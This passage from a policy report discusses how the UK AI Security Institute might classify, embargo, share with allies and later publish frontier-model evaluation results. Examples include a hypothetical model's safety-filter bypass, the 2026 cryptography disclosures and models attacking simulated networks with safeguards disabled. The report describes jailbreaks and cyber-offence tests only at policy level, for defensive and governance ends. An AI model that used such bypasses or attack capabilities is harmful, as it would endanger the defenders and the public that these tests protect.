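The caveat therefore allows sharing with only three of AISI's nine partners in the Network. It also allows sharing with New Zealanders, whose country is not a member. Three of the six excluded members (the EU, France and Japan) have treaties with the UK under which it could send them classified information, but the caveat would block those exchanges.

The excluded institutes also do work that AISI can use. According to AISI, Singapore's institute has published advice on testing complete AI systems rather than models alone, and France's has advised evaluators on what to prioritise when time and access are limited. Institutes that regularly contribute methods but never see important results may reasonably wonder what they gain from the Network.

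Germany is not a member of either group in its own right, although it has had a security agreement with Britain since 2003. An official who used either membership list to decide whom to tell would leave out Germany, which has the largest economy in Europe.

### How allies behaved in 2026

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the five countries' cyber agencies warned that frontier AI would transform both attack and defence within months. *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* (Muncaster, 2026) lists their advice: reduce the number of exposed systems, install security fixes faster, deal with old systems, tighten access and prepare for breaches. The warning and advice were public, so companies in Tokyo and Nairobi could use them as easily as those in London.

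The warning came ten days after the US had barred all foreigners, including citizens of the other four countries, from using two Anthropic models. The five governments agreed on what to tell businesses about the technology even though the US was keeping the other four from using it.

Governments outside the Five Eyes complained more openly. Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, a senior European commissioner, calling Europe "a trusted partner" and arguing that the episode showed Europe needs technological independence. The European Commission also cautioned that safety measures should not discriminate against partners. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes European frustration in July that Washington still decided which allies could use the models with the strongest cyber capabilities.

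Britain had the same problem in September, when the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US had tested them. Politico reported the request on 24 September, two days after President Trump met Prime Minister Andy Burnham in New York, and a British official confirmed it the next day. A US official gave the reason as "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already released its Mythos 5.1 model to some US organisations without giving it to AISI.

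The *Telegraph* reported on 11 October that the administration had changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) repeated the report, but neither Trump's representatives nor the companies had immediately confirmed it.

Better British markings would not have prevented this delay. Its stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and no official publicly accused AISI of leaking anything. AISI also had no result to mark, because it did not have the model. Five Eyes membership gave Britain no right to test alongside the US, and a government that wants a head start on its allies can still delay their access for weeks.

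Two days after the *Telegraph*'s report, Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises regular exchanges on model capabilities and evaluation methods. The two governments will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests. They will use "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", but they do not define this phrase.

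Using separate routes for methods and sensitive findings seems sensible. But a document sent through a Five Eyes channel need not go to all five countries. AISI could send a result to Canada alone, without applying the FIVE EYES ONLY marking that would let the other three countries see it. The two governments also need to decide which Canadian body should receive it. Canada's signals intelligence agency runs its cyber centre, and the Canadian AI Safety Institute is a separate body. A finding sent to the agency could easily fail to reach the institute's evaluators.

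### The December 2026 cryptography findings

These arrangements were tested when Anthropic and OpenAI found flaws in current cryptography that mattered to every ally. The companies told the US government, which told Britain. The US then warned the public on 2 December, three days before the companies described their involvement. The companies are keeping the exact dates of their discoveries secret, so outsiders cannot tell how long each government had to prepare.

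| Who | What is known about when they learned |
|---|---|
| US government | Before 2 December; the companies say they told it promptly |
| UK's NCSC | By 3 December, from its American partner through classified channels |
| Six other technology companies | By 2 December, when they endorsed the public warning with Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Australia | By 3 December, when its cyber agency publicly urged faster migration; any private briefing is unconfirmed |
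| Canada | By 5 December, when it published general guidance; any private briefing is unconfirmed |
| New Zealand and the other Network members | Any private briefing is unconfirmed |
| The public | 2 December, without the names of the algorithms or the method |

Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that, in the first official notice, three US bodies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. By the next day, American, British and Australian agencies were calling for a faster move to the new standards, according to Kovacs's *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026) reported that Burnham's office had also publicly agreed with the NSA's assessment.

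The six companies, which included Google, Apple and Microsoft, endorsed the warning on the day it appeared, so they had probably seen it beforehand. They may have had more notice than some of America's allies, though they may not have known anything about the flaws.

Journalists asked the NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse who had made the discovery and why the details were secret. Martin reported that he told them those questions were "for NSA". This is how originator control should work. Britain had received the finding in confidence, and the Americans would decide what else to release. But this control left British officials asking the public to trust a warning whose basis they could not discuss.

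Canada's public statement was vaguer. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Advances in artificial intelligence reinforce the need to prepare* (2026) says that AI research "could affect" some types of cryptography, and that there is no evidence it has broadly compromised modern encryption. It does not mention the two companies' findings. Canada may not have received the details, or it may have received them and chosen not to confirm them, and its statement would look much the same in either case.

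Germany's position is uncertain for the same reason. On 30 November its cyber agency was examining rumours that someone had cracked RSA-2048, a widely used encryption standard, after Elon Musk repeated them on X. The Straits Times' *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026) reported that the agency would not comment further until it had finished. The agency's response suggests that the US government had not briefed Germany, but an agency that had been briefed might have said the same thing.

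Allies also gave organisations different deadlines. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up immediately. The NCSC kept its existing target of moving the highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, and Canada kept its 2031 target. Some of the variation is reasonable, because an intelligence network needs more protection than a shop's website. But a bank with offices in London, Toronto and New York could reasonably be unsure which date to plan for.

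Many people outside government wanted to know more. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) complained that the US would not identify the affected encryption and that the experts who could explain it were staying quiet. But most allied governments could follow the advice to adopt the newer standards without those details.

The US could therefore have sent its allies a two-sentence warning a day or two early, under an embargo that ended with the public announcement. A leak would have revealed little beyond what the public was about to learn, although it might have moved markets sooner. Cyber agencies in Berlin, Paris and Tokyo could have used the time to prepare consistent advice. Britain could not properly have sent such a warning without American consent, even to countries with which it has security agreements.

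### What to share with the Network

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposed rules for deciding what the two institutes should tell the rest of the Network. An institute first asks whether sharing would build agreement, trust or technical capacity among the members. If so, it asks whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security, and whether the information includes a company's secrets. It should share the information if the answer to both questions is clearly no, but not, at least with the whole Network, if the answer to either is clearly yes. Uncertain cases should be decided individually.

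| Decision | Thurnherr's examples |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Evaluation and risk-management standards; testing software; definitions of an AI incident; lessons on running an institute |
| Decide case by case | Results shared after a model's release; detailed evaluation methods; early research; forecasts of capabilities and risks |
| Withhold from the Network | Results shared before release; access to unreleased models; companies' technical secrets; reports of cyber incidents at developers |

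Thurnherr accepts that an institute might still share the last group with a trusted ally. She worries most that companies will stop cooperating if their secrets are shared too widely. This matters a great deal to AISI because it cannot compel companies to provide models. She also warns that sharing everything could lead institutes to copy one another's methods and so miss the same dangers.

The kind of sharing in the top row of the table has worked well. The Network's members met in Seoul in 2026, compared testing tools and completed their first guidance on best practice, which they made public. Such material needs no caveat and raises few consent problems.

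The middle row depends heavily on whose model was tested. AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, and neither institute depended on Kimi's developer for early access to other models. They would have to be more careful with results on an Anthropic model, even after its release. Before each test, AISI could ask the developer which results AISI may give the Network on release day. That would make many of the uncertain cases routine.

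September's dispute fits the proposal less well. Thurnherr treats the British and American institutes as a privileged pair that decides what to share with everyone else, although she warns that they could lose that advantage. In September, Britain was itself waiting for American permission. Thurnherr expected that sharing too much would reduce an institute's access, but AISI lost access without any public complaint about its conduct. Her questions also omit the White House's stated reason, which was to defend its own systems first.

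The cryptography findings came from unreleased models, so Thurnherr's proposal would keep them from the Network but allow the US to tell Britain. That is roughly what happened. Restricting access suited the method but was less suitable for the warning. The main reason to tell anyone in December was to give partners time to protect themselves, which is not among Thurnherr's three benefits. Kenya's banks may use the same encryption as America's, so Kenya may need the warning whether or not its institute can help evaluate models.

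Thurnherr recognises that her categories are broad and recommends dividing them further. A good way to do this would be to use the seven parts of a result and also ask what each partner needs for its own defence. For Larkspur, AISI could send the headline and a short warning to all its Network partners under embargo, and the fuller method to institutes that planned to repeat the test. Only the people repairing the filters would get the bypass. The warning should also go to national cyber agencies, including Germany's, because the Network connects people who test models, many of whom are not responsible for defending a power grid.

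## Lowering the marking, publishing, and catching excessive secrecy

An institute that receives a warning under embargo knows when it may discuss the warning, but most UK markings have no end date. A SECRET document stays SECRET until its originator changes the marking, and an originator who has moved on to testing the next model has little reason to review it. Government departments normally transfer their historical records to the National Archives after 20 years, which is too late for the findings about Larkspur's capabilities to be useful.

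### Dates, events and reviews

A marking can end on a set date, after an event or after a review. An EMBARGOED marking ends on a set date. If the developer plans to repair Larkspur's filters on 14 March, AISI could embargo the headline finding until 15 March, then mark it OFFICIAL - FOR PUBLIC RELEASE.

It makes sense to lower the marking on a weakness after a specific event, because the danger falls once someone repairs the weakness, but AISI has to choose the event carefully. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes how the model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users, so a marking that ended when they were published would have ended too early. Larkspur is an easier case, because its developer can change the filters for every customer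 at once, though AISI would still have to check whether the same request works on other models.

The event may also never happen, since a developer that dislikes a finding could put off the repair. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw. If the maker meets that deadline, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can update. If the maker misses it, the team generally publishes anyway. AISI could also set a deadline but should not publish a working jailbreak automatically when it passes, because an unrepaired model might still give dangerous help with biology. Someone outside the testing team could instead decide whether the secrecy should continue.

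For the version of Larkspur that can take over a defended network, AISI might set these limits before the test:

| Part | What ends the restriction | Latest date for action |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | The developer closes the bypass | AISI publishes at least a risk level after 30 days |
| Score breakdown and method | A fixed date | Four months after Larkspur's release |
| Elicitation | A review of what the techniques could do with other models | First review four months after release |
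| Test items | AISI stops using the tests | Review every year |
| Bypass and the six transcripts that contain it | The repair reaches all users and the request fails on other models | Outside review after 90 days |

The originator decides any challenge to a marking, and the GSCP sets no deadline for an answer. The written American rules have been stricter. Under President Obama's 2009 order on classification, officials had to choose a date or event for declassification when they first classified something. The default was ten years if they could not identify an earlier date or event. People with authorised access could challenge a classification and appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies. AISI could adopt a modest version of this by having an official outside the testing team answer each challenge within ten working days.

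### Why capability findings suit a fixed date

Other developers usually reach the same capability within months, whatever AISI does with its report. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured this delay for open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run without the developer's safeguards. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

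AISI also ran the models on a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 would also save attackers money, because a long run on the network cost about $46 with it and $85 with either Opus model.

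The estimate may slightly overstate the gap, because AISI did little to draw out the open models' best performance. AISI also could not predict whether open models would soon match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. A separate index from the research organisation Epoch AI gives a similar figure for a newer model, GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 matched the score the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier.

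Suppose the developer releases Larkspur on 1 March. At the short end of AISI's range, criminals could download a model with similar cyber skills by 1 July. A breakdown of Larkspur's scores would then give them little they could not learn by testing the open model themselves, but it would still help a hospital choose its defences. AISI could set 1 July as the publication date before it knows the result, so the date would not reveal whether Larkspur passed.

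The same argument does not cover elicitation techniques. A scaffold that raised Larkspur's score from 19 to 31 might do the same for an open model with no working filters, so the scaffold could become more dangerous as open models catch up. The gap is also of little use for judging biological risks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts it at 4 to 8 months for AI capabilities in general, but biological instructions stay dangerous much longer than software flaws do.

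AISI already publishes some worrying results quickly. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. The network had no planted route for an attacker. By naming the models and publishing the result, AISI showed defenders how quickly AI had improved since April.

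### How often officials get markings wrong

The best-known audits of markings are American and fairly old. In 2006 the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises federal classification, examined agencies' withdrawal of at least 25,315 records from public access at the US National Archives. It re-examined a sample of 1,353 and judged that 24% clearly did not qualify for classification and another 12% were questionable.

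The same year, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, read 111 recently classified documents from five offices under the Defense Secretary. It questioned the classification of 29 of them (26%) and found at least one marking error in 92 (83%). Many of the errors were missing details, such as the source of a classification or the date it should end, so later readers cannot tell whom to ask or when the secrecy expires.

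Both audits measured whether a second group of officials agreed with the first, but not how much harm the secrecy caused or prevented. GAO did not choose its documents at random, so its 26% figure cannot be generalized to the whole department, and the Archives audit covered records already singled out for withdrawal. Both audits looked only at classified documents, so they could not find unclassified ones that needed more protection.

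Even so, officials' incentives make over-marking likely. An analyst who marks a jailbreak too low may lose their clearance if it leaks. If the analyst marks it too high, a hospital may not receive a warning, but probably nobody will trace that to the marking.

The UK has better figures on data breaches than on markings. The National Audit Office found that the 17 largest departments recorded 8,995 data breaches in 2014-15. HM Revenue & Customs and the Ministry of Justice recorded nearly all of them, which probably reflects differences in how departments counted breaches more than differences in how careful they were.

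Two leaks show how little a marking can do alone. In June 2021 a member of the public found almost 50 pages of Ministry of Defence papers at a bus stop in Kent, including one marked SECRET and for UK eyes only. In 2022 and 2023 Jack Teixeira, an IT worker in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted secret American documents in online chat groups. He was a US citizen with Top Secret clearance, so neither vetting nor a nationality rule stopped him. An Air Force inquiry found that colleagues had seen him looking at intelligence he did not need, but had not reported it properly.

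Public cases like these leave out the most successful thefts, since a foreign intelligence service that copies a document has no reason to announce it. Small slips can also go unnoticed. In AISI's post of 1 December, the NCSC's name linked to the address of a file on an internal government system. The address included a project name, though opening the file would presumably require a login.

### The H5N1 papers

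In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended publishing the main conclusions without the details someone would need to repeat the work. The US government would find a way to give those details to scientists and health officials with a legitimate need.

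That plan lasted about three months. In February 2012 the World Health Organization gathered 22 experts in Geneva, and they could not see how to build such a system quickly. Nobody had settled who would hold the details, who would judge each request, or what would stop a recipient from passing the details on. The experts preferred that both papers be published in full after a delay.

American law also made it hard to share the methods only with people who needed them. The government had no clear legal basis for withholding unclassified research from freedom-of-information requests. Export rules generally exempt research intended for publication, so keeping the methods private could have meant that a licence was needed to send them abroad, including to Asia, where some of the people who most needed them were tracking H5N1. The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before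 he sent his revised paper to *Science*.

The board met again in March and read revised papers, which explained the risks and benefits more clearly. It supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both had appeared in full by the end of June. The board changed its position partly because it judged the revised papers differently, and partly because it accepted that restricted sharing would not work.

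Some of these problems are smaller for AISI. It needs to send the Larkspur bypass to a few engineers, whereas the flu researchers wanted to reach laboratories and health agencies in many countries. British freedom-of-information law has exemptions that could cover a dangerous method. AISI's staff do not depend on journals to publish a jailbreak. The secrecy can also end once the developer repairs the model, while people's vulnerability to flu has no equivalent repair.

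Export rules still apply and disputes over who qualifies still arise, especially with biological findings. The most useful warning may be the timing of the H5N1 plan, which the board proposed after the scientists had finished the work, Fouchier had described it at a conference and reviewers had read the papers. Before it starts a biological test, AISI should settle who holds the details and who may receive them.

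### A testing framework that nobody outside may read

Excessive secrecy is harder to detect when it covers the rules as well as the results, as with the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported on 3 August that officials had finished the framework on time. The order classified the benchmark and threshold but not the framework. An official said the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" the framework to everyone just because it was unclassified.

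The next day officials briefed companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would get the details, so researchers and US allies would have to guess at them. Critics quoted in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) worried that this could give favoured companies a head start. But some details came out on the day of the briefing, when Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework covered closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and excluded open models.

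Protect Democracy, a campaign group, requested the text on 7 August and asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was using. On 1 September it sued four agencies to enforce the request (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). More than two dozen organisations from the left and right also publicly asked the White House to release the framework (Ashley Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

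The first release, in September, ran to 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that officials had blacked out nearly everything except the names of two people on the emails. The two sides then reached an agreement on producing records, but the administration still refused to release the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

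Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) gives the details of that refusal, dated 30 October:

| Record | Length | Main grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 pages | National security; a cybersecurity information-sharing law; internal deliberations |
| A draft executive order from May | 7 pages | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
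| 28 messages to AI companies about approved "trusted partners" | 46 pages | National security; the information-sharing law; confidential customer lists |

The customer lists are a plausible reason for withholding some of the messages, but the case for withholding the whole framework is weaker. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, and in August an official had answered questions about the framework by talking about unclassified material. Officials may have classified it later, or it may have contained a classified section from the start. In their refusal, officials also predicted "grave damage" from disclosure, whereas the American standards are "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. They decided that not even one sentence could be released separately, although the press had already reported what kinds of model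 the framework covered.

The delay also mattered. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) described the records' value as "measured in weeks", partly because Congress might have to vote on related legal protections by 30 September, but the refusal came 12 weeks after the request. Even if a court eventually orders the government to publish the records, companies will already have submitted models under rules the public could not examine.

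The framework also gives outsiders little chance to catch a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes publishing the criteria for trusted partners and bringing in federally funded research centres with secure facilities. These centres take no money from AI developers, which would help, but many depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. An auditor chosen by Congress would be more independent.

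### Did CAISI stop publishing?

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 9 June 2026 that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes the instruction as a pause while the government put the new executive order into effect, and notes that the *Journal* relied on unnamed sources.

Three weeks later Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible. He argued that CAISI's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). His letter only weakly confirms the halt, because it cites the *Journal* article (Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

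CNN's own sources gave a similar account in August. Hadas Gold's *‘It feels like early COVID’* reported that the White House had told CAISI to delete its May announcement of new testing agreements and then to stop communicating with the public, and had kept it out of meetings between agencies. In November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), said that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader.

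The halt had at least one exception. On 23 July the centre and AISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that they found the Chinese model trailed the best American ones on offensive cyber tasks, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. The evidence still supports a real and lasting restriction, but the government has not published the instruction itself.

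That exception could let a government publish unflattering results for foreign models while holding back those for domestic ones. The public would then get a distorted picture even if every report were accurate. The centre's independence is also a concern. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) says that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

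### What outsiders can learn from the missing parts

A redacted report can reach the right conclusion and still mislead its readers. Suppose Larkspur's developer publishes a risk report that rates the danger as low but omits several cases in which its monitoring missed obvious misuse. An outside reviewer who saw those cases might lose confidence in the monitoring but still agree that the danger was low, because Larkspur had failed the hardest tests.

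Each redaction may be reasonable, but together they can give a false picture. People who read only the public version would then trust the monitoring too much, which could matter a great deal once the developer released a more capable model. The developer should therefore let an outsider compare the full and public versions.

Publication also allows people to act whom the author never thought to notify. Anthropic's attack on the HAWK signature scheme did not affect systems in use, and once Anthropic explained it, any cryptographer could check the work and look for a repair. If Anthropic had privately told only a few officials, everyone else studying the scheme would have been unaware of its weakness.

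### Checks an auditor could run

An auditor should start by re-marking old results. AISI could give two cleared reviewers from outside the testing team a random sample of its files, with the original markings removed. The sample should include unrestricted files, so the reviewers can find material marked too low as well as too high. If they judged 20 out of 100 files over-marked, the 95% confidence interval for the over-marking rate would be about 13% to 29%.

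The reviewers will sometimes agree by luck. Suppose each marks 90% of the files OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE and the other 10% SECRET. They would agree on 82% of files by chance alone (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the reviewers agreed on 85% of the files, kappa would be (0.85 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A score this low would suggest that the marking guide needs clearer examples and that the auditor should be slow to blame the officials who used it.

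The auditor should also measure how long each restriction lasts, including those still in force. Suppose AISI restricts ten findings and releases four after a month, while the other six are still secret a year later. The average for the released findings alone is one month, but the median for all ten is more than a year.

| Check | Possible sign of trouble | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Marking a random sample again | Reviewers often choose a lower or higher marking | Both reviewers may share the same habits |
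| Time to downgrade | Many restrictions outlast their review date | A quick release may still come too late for defenders |
| Refused requests and challenges | An outsider overturns many refusals | People cannot request a document they do not know exists |
| Comparing full and public reports | Readers of the two versions choose different risk levels | The full report may itself omit evidence |
| Comparing published and unpublished results | AISI publishes "cannot" results sooner, or one country's models more often | A small number of tests may produce a pattern by chance |

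AISI might refuse few requests because it is open or because companies have stopped asking, so refusal rates need careful interpretation. The auditor could interview engineers, power companies and allied institutes that received only part of a result, and ask what they later wished they had known.

Publishing the totals each year would not expose any jailbreak. The auditor would still need access to the SECRET files and the right to report that AISI had classified too much, without AISI approving the wording. The National Audit Office could do the audit with security-cleared staff, since it already audits government departments and reports to Parliament.
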